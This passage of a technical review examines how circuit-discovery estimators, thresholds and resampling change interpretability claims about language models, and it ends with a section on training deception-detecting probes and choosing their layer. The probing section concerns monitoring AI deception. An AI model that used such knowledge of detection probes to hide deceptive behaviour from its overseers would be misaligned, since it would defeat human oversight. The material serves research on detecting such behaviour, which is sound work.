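$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L(x)$$

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L(x) is the rate at which the metric L changes with v's input on the clean prompt. The formula assumes that this rate stays the same all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one. In return, a few runs of the model are enough to score every edge.

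The assumption fails where the metric is flat. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov addressed this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) by averaging the slope over m blends of the corrupted and clean inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. Their variant, EAP-IG, gives the score

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(x_{\text{corr}}+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x_{\text{corr}})\right)$$

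Suppose an edge carries the value 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric equals that value, capped at 1. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the exact score is −1.

| Method | Average slope | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | not used | −1 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the slopes at the two ends | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| EAP-IG, 10 steps | 0.3 | −0.9 |

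EAP misses the edge entirely, and EAP-IG requires researchers to make another choice, the number of steps. With more steps, the score approaches −1 here, but in a real network it may not approach the exact value, because blending the inputs changes every component at once, while exact patching changes a single edge.

Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the slope with a different signal passed backward through the network. On the same prompt, the two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Switching the estimator also changed the circuit more than switching the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

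### How much scores and circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured the variation between prompts with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. In the five-prompt example, it is 1.6 for edge A and 0 for edge B. For edges in GPT-2 small, it was often close to 0.5 with exact scores and above 1 with EAP. The 0.5 reflects real differences between prompts. EAP involves no randomness, so the increase comes from its approximation error, which varies from prompt to prompt.

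An average can be reliable even when the coefficient of variation is high. With 100 prompts and a coefficient of 1, the standard error of the mean is 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to tell a strong edge from a weak one, but not to rank two edges near the cutoff whose effects differ by a few percent.

To see how much this changes the circuit, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts with replacement, ran EAP-IG on each, and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They also tried fresh datasets and paraphrased prompts. The tasks were IOI, completing a date range with a later year, and matching verbs to singular or plural nouns. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. In the table below, circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

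| Model and task | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, fresh datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dates | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Llama-Instruct, dates | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Llama, verbs | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
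| Llama-Instruct, verbs | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.440 |

The averages are not quite comparable because the paraphrase column has no figure for the verb task. On the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues found much more stable circuits across fresh datasets than across bootstrap samples. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, but this is doubtful because a bootstrap sample and a fresh sample of the same size should vary by about the same amount. On IOI, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits also had an error of 0.66 under bootstrap but only 0.15 on fresh datasets, a gap that redrawing the same prompts would not normally produce. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the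 size of the dataset or the kind of prompt.

Changing the settings also changed some of the circuits. On IOI, ranking edges by the median of their scores instead of the sum (which gives the same ranking as the mean) selected the same 20 edges in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.385. In the instruction-tuned version the overlap was 0.182, with circuits of 7 and 6 edges sharing two.

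Changing two settings at once sometimes left almost no overlap between circuits. On the date task in Llama-Instruct, changing both the aggregation rule and the replacement value gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three, a Jaccard index of 0.086. On IOI, changing the estimator and the aggregation rule left one shared edge, a Jaccard index of 0.071.

The lowest index in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.016, comes from a difference in circuit size. One estimator gave an IOI circuit of 448 edges and another gave one of 7. The index equals 7/448, so the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

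### Disagreement between poor circuits

Many of these circuits are poor explanations of the model's behavior. The Llama-Instruct circuits from the settings comparison had 3 to 33 edges, and their predictions differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of IOI inputs and 73% to 76% of verb-task inputs. If two circuits both fail to reproduce a behavior, a mismatch between them is weak evidence that the behavior lacks a stable location.

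Most circuits for the date task had a lower error, about 0.20. The five circuits that Méloux and colleagues tested by patching in corrupted activations ranged from 10 to 23 edges, and some had few edges in common, but all five had the same error and the same KL divergence to two significant figures. The choice of edges apparently made almost no difference to the output. An empty circuit might have scored about as well, and testing one would show how much of the agreement the edges account for.

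In the fairest test, GPT-2 small on IOI, the bootstrap circuits matched the full model on 89% of inputs but overlapped by only 0.67. Two 20-edge circuits with that overlap share 16 edges and each have four that the other lacks. The instability is therefore real, but in this case it looks more like uncertainty about the edges near the cutoff than like finding a different mechanism each time.

### A reporting bar of 0.8

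Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable and ask for wider discussion.

Two circuits of 20 edges must share at least 18 to meet the threshold, since sharing 17 of 23 distinct edges gives only 0.74. Only one of the eight combinations in the table passes, GPT-2 small on the verb task, and its circuit is a single edge. A circuit that contained every edge in the model would also pass. The index counts all edges equally, so a circuit can fail even if its core is stable and only a few weak edges change.

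A stable circuit may also contain little that is specific to the task. Li and Subramani found that for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were far less consistent across prompts but much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points. A threshold based on stability alone would favor the less specific circuits.

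Reporting the index is still worthwhile, because without it readers can't tell whether a second sample of prompts would have given the same circuit. The index is easier to interpret when reported with the circuit's size, its error, and the score of an empty circuit or a random one of the same size. The case for treating 0.8 as a pass mark is weaker.

### Prompt families

Averages are also misleading when a model solves different prompts in different ways. Suppose edge P has an effect of 1.0 on half of the prompts and none on the other half, edge Q does the reverse, and edge R has an effect of 0.4 on all of them. If only two edges can be kept, ranking by mean effect selects P and Q, even though no prompt depends on both. If 70% of the prompts are of the first kind, the same ranking selects P and R, although the model has not changed.

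Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked for such families in IOI. They combined 15 wordings with two name orders and wrote 100 prompts for each combination, 3,000 in total. For every prompt that a model answered correctly, they worked backward from the output. At each attention head, they looked for a small set of incoming signals whose removal would stop the head from attending to a given token. They then grouped the resulting circuits by Jaccard distance.

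In GPT-2 small, the circuits split mainly by name order. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues' automated labeling describes as the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes the same feature at the final "to", and a name mover head matches the two and copies "Kelly". When the right name comes first, that feature can't identify it, and the model relies on more general information about structure and position. The same name mover head takes part in both cases but receives very different signals, so a list of important heads would not show the difference.

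The grouping depended on the model. Pythia-160M, which is similar to GPT-2 small in size and design, grouped mostly by wording, and Gemma-2 2B showed no clean split by either. The grouping also depended on what Franco and colleagues compared. The families were sharpest with individual signals and weaker with only heads and blocks.

The families explain a modest part of the variation between circuits, most of which remains within each family. In GPT-2 small, circuits for prompts with the same name order were on average only 2% to 4% closer to each other than circuits across the whole dataset. In Pythia-160M, circuits for prompts with the same wording were 8% to 22% closer.

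Franco and colleagues suggest that families, groups of prompts that rely on different circuits, could help explain the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. Differences between families can't account for much of the bootstrap result unless the circuits have many edges near the cutoff. In a dataset of 100 prompts split evenly between two families, the share of each family in a bootstrap sample has a standard deviation of only five percentage points. The mix matters more between studies, because two researchers can write sets of prompts with very different proportions. A researcher who knows what the families are can avoid this problem by reporting a circuit for each one, as Franco and colleagues do by picking the most central circuit in each family.

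### Certified Circuits

Bootstrap resampling measures instability after the fact. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead build a circuit with a guarantee against changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt at random with probability p.
2. Run the algorithm on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this, 1,000 times in their experiments, and count how often each edge enters the circuit.
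4. Keep an edge if the counts show with high confidence that its inclusion rate is above a threshold τ. Exclude it if its exclusion rate is above τ, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out.

The guarantee works because a changed prompt can affect only the runs in which it survives deletion. If someone changes r prompts, all of them are deleted with probability pʳ, and those runs come out as before. An edge's inclusion rate can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that starts above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, which gives

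$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

For IOI in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.90 and p = 0.95, so r = 9. The guarantee covers any combination of up to nine added, removed or replaced prompts.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same under such changes, but they prove only that the majority vote on a certified edge will not flip. With these settings, nine changes could lower an edge's inclusion rate from 0.91 to 0.54. That is still a majority, but because it is below 0.90, the procedure would abstain and the edge would drop out of the circuit.

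The largest guarantees require deleting nearly all the prompts. To cover 59 changes on the date task, Anani and colleagues deleted each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average. About 37% of runs would have no prompts left, so the result also depends on how the procedure handles an empty dataset.

The certified circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG alone. On IOI, both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified circuit used 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, while the EAP-IG circuit used 30%. On a harder version of IOI with distracting text added, the certified circuit reached 91% accuracy and the EAP-IG circuit 85%. Part of the advantage may come from selection, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and p for each task and reported the one with the highest accuracy, choosing the smaller circuit in a tie. On image classifiers, where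 they used a single setting by default, certified circuits also beat a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold seems to help beyond averaging.

The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts. A different metric, replacement value or estimator can still give a different circuit. An entirely new set of 100 prompts can too, because it amounts to 100 changes.

The procedure would also remove the differences between prompt families. If each run keeps about one prompt, an edge that GPT-2 small uses for only one name order would appear in at most about half of the runs. The procedure would abstain on that edge, and the certified circuit would contain only the edges used for both name orders.

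## Thresholds that decide which neurons, features and edges count

Once a researcher has combined the effects across prompts, every component has one score. A localization claim either includes or excludes each component, so the researcher also has to choose a cut-off. How much this choice matters depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose the six highest-scoring heads in each of two models have these scores.

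| Model | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Head 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a gap | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Without a gap | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

In the first model, any cut-off between 0.06 and 0.80 selects the same three heads. In the second, a cut-off of 0.6 selects two heads, 0.5 selects three and 0.4 selects four, and the scores give no reason to prefer one of these cut-offs. More prompts would make the scores more precise, but they wouldn't create a wide gap between high and low scores like the one in the first model.

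### Units in image classifiers

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether single units in image classifiers detect visual concepts such as lamps or wheels. They used a large set of images in which people had labeled the concepts pixel by pixel, and did the following for each unit:

1. Mark the places where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%.
2. Compute the Jaccard index, which vision researchers call intersection over union, between the marked pixels and those labeled with a concept.
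3. Call the unit a detector of the concept if the result is above 0.04.

If the two regions are the same size, a score of 0.04 means only about 8% of each overlaps the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this score is surprisingly low, that Bau and colleagues do not explain it, and that even their best examples reach only 0.30.

Bau and colleagues write that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank against each other. The stable ranking doesn't show that a particular unit is a lamp detector, but it does support their comparisons, such as the finding that randomly rotating one layer's representation cut the number of distinct detected concepts by 80%. Some evidence for the individual labels comes from human raters, who accepted 71% of them in the last convolutional layer, compared with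 91% of labels written by people.

The 0.5% in the first step also affects which labels neurons get. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that a lower activation threshold favors color labels, while a strict one favors objects. The paper attributes this to neurons recognizing different concepts at different activation levels, and argues against region size as the explanation. But size probably accounts for some of the effect. Each pixel has one of eleven color names, so the average color covers about 9% of the pixels. A unit active on 0.5% of the pixels can score at most 0.5/9, or about 0.06, for such a color, even if all its activity falls inside it. A unit active on 20% of the pixels can score up to 9/20, or 0.45.

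### Knowledge neurons

The best-known threshold-based claim about language models is that facts are located in a few "knowledge neurons". Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value and adding up the slope of the correct answer's probability along the way:

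$$\operatorname{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer. Because only one neuron changes, the score equals the drop in P from setting that neuron to zero, apart from the error of approximating the integral in 20 steps.

Dai and colleagues then applied two thresholds. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. Of these, they kept the neurons that passed the first threshold on more than 70% of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. They then raised or lowered this percentage in steps of 5 points until the average number of neurons was between two and five.

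"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. This is not evidence that facts are concentrated in about four neurons, because the procedure would have given two to five for almost any behavior. The cut-off at 0.2 times the maximum score can also make the selection depend on a single neuron's score. If the top neuron scores 1.0 and ten others score 0.19, only the top one passes. If the top score falls to 0.9, the cut-off falls to 0.18 and all eleven pass.

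The interventions are better evidence. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average. Dai and colleagues also selected neurons by activation alone, using the same thresholding procedure, and got a similar number (3.96 per fact), but zeroing those lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar in BERT. The procedure located singular "this" and "that" in one neuron and plural "these" and "those" in another. It selected the plural neuron for every pair of a plural determiner and a noun. Yet suppressing the selected neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong form. Suppression also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often precedes plural nouns but doesn't have to,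 so the plural neuron seems to track which words occur together as well as grammatical number.

To avoid the two thresholds, Niu and colleagues proposed a measure of how similar the neuron scores are from prompt to prompt. They scale each prompt's list of scores to length 1, put the n lists side by side in a matrix, and compute

$$R^2=\frac{\sigma_1^2-1}{n-1}$$

where σ₁ is the matrix's largest singular value. The result is 1 if every prompt gives the same pattern and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. Facts and grammar scored in the same range. This measure has no cut-off, but it measures consistency, which is a different property from concentration. If every prompt spread its scores evenly over all 36,864 neurons, R² would be 1 even though nothing was localized.

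Other studies have changed the definition of "knowledge neuron", so the term refers to sets of neurons selected in different ways. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025) uses a cut-off of 0.1 times the maximum. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), which looks for neurons that help a model spell a word, takes the top 1% of neurons for each of 1,000 tokens and keeps those that appear for at least 75% of the tokens.

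*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a replication whose results were opposite to those of Dai and colleagues. On 20 prompts, an average of 7.3 of the top 20 neurons in one layer belonged to a single group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance, and eight neurons appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that these neurons direct the processing and do not store facts. The two studies are hard to compare because the replication used a fixed top 20 in a single layer, while Dai and colleagues used a relative cut-off across all layers of BERT. Since a positive score should mean that zeroing the neuron lowers that probability, the reversal suggests either strong interactions among the 20 neurons or a ranking that ignored the sign of the scores.

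### Hallucination neurons

Researchers can also let a probe select the neurons. Gao and colleagues used one to identify "H-neurons", a small set of neurons said to detect and influence hallucination. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using two 4-billion-parameter models and a stricter way of labeling answers. They asked each question ten times, kept the questions the model got right every time or never, and trained a probe on 348,160 neurons to tell the two groups apart. The probe's L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of its weights, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Any neuron with a nonzero weight counts as an H-neuron, so the strength of the penalty acts as the threshold.

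The probe on the model Gemma 3 4B used only four to nine neurons per dataset and still worked. It ranked a wrongly answered question above a correctly answered one 81% of the time on general trivia and 97% of the time on biomedical questions, where guessing would give 50%. The particular neurons were much less stable:

- 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the probe had not selected. An L1 penalty tends to pick one of a correlated group more or less arbitrarily.
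- When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the selected sets had average Jaccard indices of 0.45 to 0.69.
- Under an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most 25% of the H-neurons were among the same number of top-ranked neurons.

On trivia, suppressing the H-neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues treat this as confirmation of a causal effect, because the drop was statistically significant and larger than the drop from suppressing random neurons in the same layers. But suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the effect was not specific to the H-neurons. The drop is also odd, because suppressing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy, unless the model refused more often (refusals counted as wrong). The study supports the claim that a few neurons are enough to detect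 hallucination, but not that hallucination happens in those neurons.

### Fixed percentages

Another common rule is to keep a fixed top percentage of units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. When they selected units separately on each half of the sentences, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, compared with 1% for random sets. These sets are much more stable than most of the circuits in the previous section.

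They then set the selected units to zero and compared the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with the loss from random units.

| Share of units removed | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

At every percentage, removing the selected units did more damage than removing the same number at random, but at 5% the difference was small. The averaged results also varied widely between models. Removing the top 1% lowered Gemma's score by 20.91 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.76.

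Han, Andreas and colleagues (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026) used a top 0.1% rule to argue that language models have separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They scored neurons on 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, and repeated the analysis at four thresholds. In the table below, overlap is the Jaccard index averaged over all six models, while the accuracy losses come from removing one task's neurons in Qwen2.5-32B alone.

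| Neurons selected per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Accuracy loss, same domain | Accuracy loss, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Tasks in the same domain share more neurons at every threshold, and Han and colleagues are right to call that result robust. But how modular the models look depends on the threshold. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across domains is 5.4 at the strictest threshold and 1.4 at the loosest. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% of neurons would have an overlap of only about 2.6%, so chance explains a small part of the 10.2%. The neurons with the largest effects are specialized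 and those ranked lower are much less so, so a researcher's choice of threshold determines which of these becomes the main finding.

Even when the percentage of neurons to select is fixed, the selection depends on how the neurons are scored. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods for finding language-specific neurons. With both set to 1%, two of the methods selected 90 and 91 neurons in the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B and agreed on 34, a Jaccard index of 0.23. In the first layer, they selected 43 and 22 and agreed on one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models and concluded that some language-specific structure can be located in most of them, but that which language can be located, and how cleanly, depends on how the analyst measures importance.

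Comparing the selected set with random sets of the same size, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did, is a good safeguard with any of these rules. Without that comparison, the results of two other studies would have looked like localization. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probes on about ten selected neurons could detect ungrammatical sentences, but probes on random neurons also did well above chance. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), damaging units chosen for their response to language reproduced patients' overall error patterns no better than damaging the same number of random units.

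### ACDC and the top k edges

The two main options for selecting edges are ACDC's threshold τ and a fixed number k of top-scoring edges. The threshold limits how much each removal may raise the KL divergence from the full model. ACDC measures each increase with all previously removed edges still missing, whereas most top-k methods score each edge in the intact model.

A top-k rule and ACDC can select different edges when some edges are redundant. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and either is enough. Removing one alone does nothing, so both score zero and a top-k rule leaves both out. ACDC removes whichever it visits first, which makes the other essential, so it keeps the second. The resulting circuit works, but which of the two edges it includes depends on the order in which ACDC visited them.

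The threshold τ also does little to limit the total increase in divergence. The final circuit's divergence is the sum of the increases from all the removed edges, and ACDC may remove more than 30,000 of them. With τ = 0.001, the increases could in principle add up to 30, and the resulting circuit would be very poor. A top-k rule fixes the circuit's size but doesn't guarantee its quality either, because the same k may be larger than one task needs and too small for another.

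Some components appear only at extreme thresholds. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered the IOI heads that work against the right answer only when the threshold τ was very small. A researcher who used a larger τ might conclude that GPT-2 small has no such heads.

Researchers usually try a range of thresholds and pick one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran ACDC at many values of the threshold τ, discarded circuits for which another was both smaller and closer to the full model, and filtered the rest. These automatic steps rule out clearly bad thresholds, but a human reviewer then used judgment to select one for each model. *LAWFUL* (2026) avoids this judgment by returning a series of circuits that retain at least 30%, 40% and so on up to 90% of the model's score. Each circuit contains the one before, so readers can see at what level a component enters.

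Even a perfect faithfulness test, with no tolerance for researchers to choose, would not guarantee a unique circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components whose outputs are combined by XOR (⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of those outputs are 1.

| Component | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
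|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

Everything cancels except v₁, so the network outputs x₂. If a researcher deletes components one at a time and requires the output to stay exactly the same, only v₆ can be removed. The search stops at the other five components, although v₁ alone would reproduce the output, and so would the non-overlapping set of v₂ and v₄.

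### Pruning attribution graphs

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which divide the model into learned features instead of heads and neurons. The features come from transcoders, networks related to sparse autoencoders but trained to reproduce the output of MLP blocks. The graph's nodes are the features active on one prompt, the input tokens, the output logits, and error terms for what the features do not capture. The edges show how strongly each node directly affects another.

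An unpruned graph is too large to read, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges that together account for a chosen share of the influence on the output. For example, if ten nodes contribute 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 percent, a threshold of 0.6 keeps two nodes, 0.8 keeps four and 0.9 keeps six. If the ten nodes each contributed 10 percent, the same thresholds would keep six, eight and nine. Unlike with a top-k rule, the size of the circuit depends on how concentrated the influence is. This method still doesn't provide a natural cutoff, and the researcher has to choose one threshold for nodes and another for edges.

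### CIRCUS

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes the same graph under a whole family of settings and counts how often each edge survives. If edge e survives n(e) of the B settings, its stability is

$$s(e)=\frac{n(e)}{B}$$

Edges that survive every setting form the consensus circuit, or core. Parekh calls an edge contingent if it survives at least half of the settings but not all, and treats the remaining edges as noise.

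Looking for edges that survive several threshold settings is useful only if the settings are not nested. If the strictest of three settings keeps edges 1 and 2, the next keeps 1 to 4, and the loosest keeps 1 to 8, the edges common to all three are just those the strictest setting keeps. Parekh found this on all 50 prompts when he used three nested settings on Gemma-2-2B. To avoid this, he paired low node thresholds with high edge thresholds, and vice versa. A node threshold of 0.6 with an edge threshold of 0.99 keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, while 0.9 with 0.95 keeps more nodes but fewer of their edges.

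With nine settings of this kind, the average Jaccard index between the pruned circuits was 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 on Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts were short factual questions, 50 for Gemma and 20 for Llama. The consensus circuit was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits. It matched one of the individual circuits on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the 20 Llama prompts. The extra computation took 0.19 seconds per graph.

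To test whether the consensus circuits matter causally, Parekh took node activations from a prompt with a different answer, patched them in, and measured how far the logits moved toward that answer.

| Nodes patched | Average shift |
|---|---|
| All nodes in the union | 34.2 |
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 |
| Same number of random nodes | 6.8 |
| Same number of nodes with matching influence | 1.6 |

The consensus nodes did much better than both controls on these 20 prompts. Nodes with matching influence did worse than random ones, which is strange because influence is supposed to measure how much a node affects the output. The result also may not support choosing nodes by consensus. The paper's summary of its experiments with three settings includes the same difference of 17.8 between consensus and matched nodes. If those were the nested settings, the consensus was just the strictest circuit,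 and the test did not show that agreement between settings adds anything.

In the same experiments, an edge's stability had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the estimated effect of ablating it. The correlation may be low partly because three settings allow only three levels of stability. Still, an edge that survives changes in the thresholds does not necessarily have a large effect on the model.

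The paper's comparisons of influence are harder to interpret. Parekh defines the influence a circuit retains as the sum of its absolute edge weights, and reports that the consensus circuit usually retained more influence than the same number of top-ranked edges. No set of edges can have a larger sum than the same number of edges with the largest absolute weights, so the ranking must have used some other measure. The reported shares also total more than 100%, since the core retains 78% of the influence and the contingent edges carry another 45%.

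The stability scores apply only to the chosen family of settings, as Parekh acknowledges. The consensus had 625 edges with one set of three settings, 887 with another, and roughly 180 to 265 with a grid of 25. Adding a setting can remove edges from the consensus but never add them. Researchers using CIRCUS therefore choose a family of settings instead of a single threshold, which is an improvement mainly because readers can see which edges depend on that choice.

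### Scoring over many circuit sizes

The benchmark MIB, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) presented in *MIB*, compares circuit discovery methods without choosing a single cut-off. For each method, it builds circuits containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. It then computes the faithfulness of each circuit C:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

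Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated. The empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

MIB summarizes the curve of faithfulness against circuit size in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Leaving out the IOI heads that lower the right answer's score can push faithfulness above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

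On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75 and circuits from the best methods had 0.02 to 0.03, so the benchmark separates good rankings of edges from bad ones. Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, again across all thresholds. The best method ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it 81% of the time. Exact patching did so 28% of the time, less often than random scores (44%), possibly because it was slow and so they ran it on fewer prompts.

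MIB scores methods across a range of circuit sizes instead of at one size, but the score still depends on how those sizes are weighted. MIB computes an area over the share of edges in the circuit, so circuits with 10% to 100% of the edges determine about 90% of the score, and those with less than 1% determine about 1%. The 68-edge circuit that ACDC found for completing date ranges contains about 0.2% of GPT-2 small's edges. A method could be much better than others at finding circuits that small and still score barely higher on the benchmark.

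The corrupted prompts and the metric also stay fixed. On IOI in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it scored edges using activations from corrupted prompts and 0.28 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the benchmark ablates edges with activations from corrupted prompts. The version that uses averages might do better on a benchmark that also ablated with averages.

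A good score applies to a method's whole ranking of edges, so anyone who wants to name the heads or edges responsible for a behavior still has to choose a cutoff.

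## Choosing layers, token positions and probes

Probing studies usually report a layer as the location, whereas circuit studies report heads or edges. A researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict a property from each layer's activations, plots accuracy by layer, and concludes that the property is represented where accuracy is highest, for example "in layer 14".

### From a probe to a layer

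For a deception probe, the examples are responses labeled honest or deceptive, and the activations are usually the residual stream at one layer, written as a vector h. The most common probe is logistic regression, which computes

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts w and b until the probe assigns high probabilities to the correct labels, and a penalty λ‖w‖² keeps the weights small. The vector w is a direction in activation space. A simpler probe, difference of means, uses the direction from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one.

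The researcher then tests the probe on new responses. Many studies report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Probe performance often has no clear peak across layers. *Rift* (2026) reports a lie-detecting probe with an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer of a small Qwen model, and warns that the probe may have learned the template of the lies. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20, and 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. They chose layer 12 because their rule was to take the earliest of the best layers. A rule that accepted any layer within 0.004 of the maximum would have allowed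 any of ten layers.

Transformers tend to produce such plateaus because whatever one layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A probe that succeeds at layer 14 may be reading what layer 9 wrote. The layer where the curve rises is therefore better evidence of where the model computes a property than the layer where it peaks.

### The choices behind a curve

A probing study involves at least five choices that can change the result.

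1. Layers. The researcher can test every layer or a sample of them, and can pick the peak, the first layer near the peak, or a range.
2. Token positions. A response has many tokens, and the probe can use the last one, an average over all of them, or a weighted average with learned weights (attention pooling).
3. Probe type and regularization. Besides the two linear probes above, researchers use small neural networks, and each type has settings such as λ.
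4. Training contrast. The two classes can be true and false statements, honest and deceptive instructions, or honest and deceptive answers to the same question.
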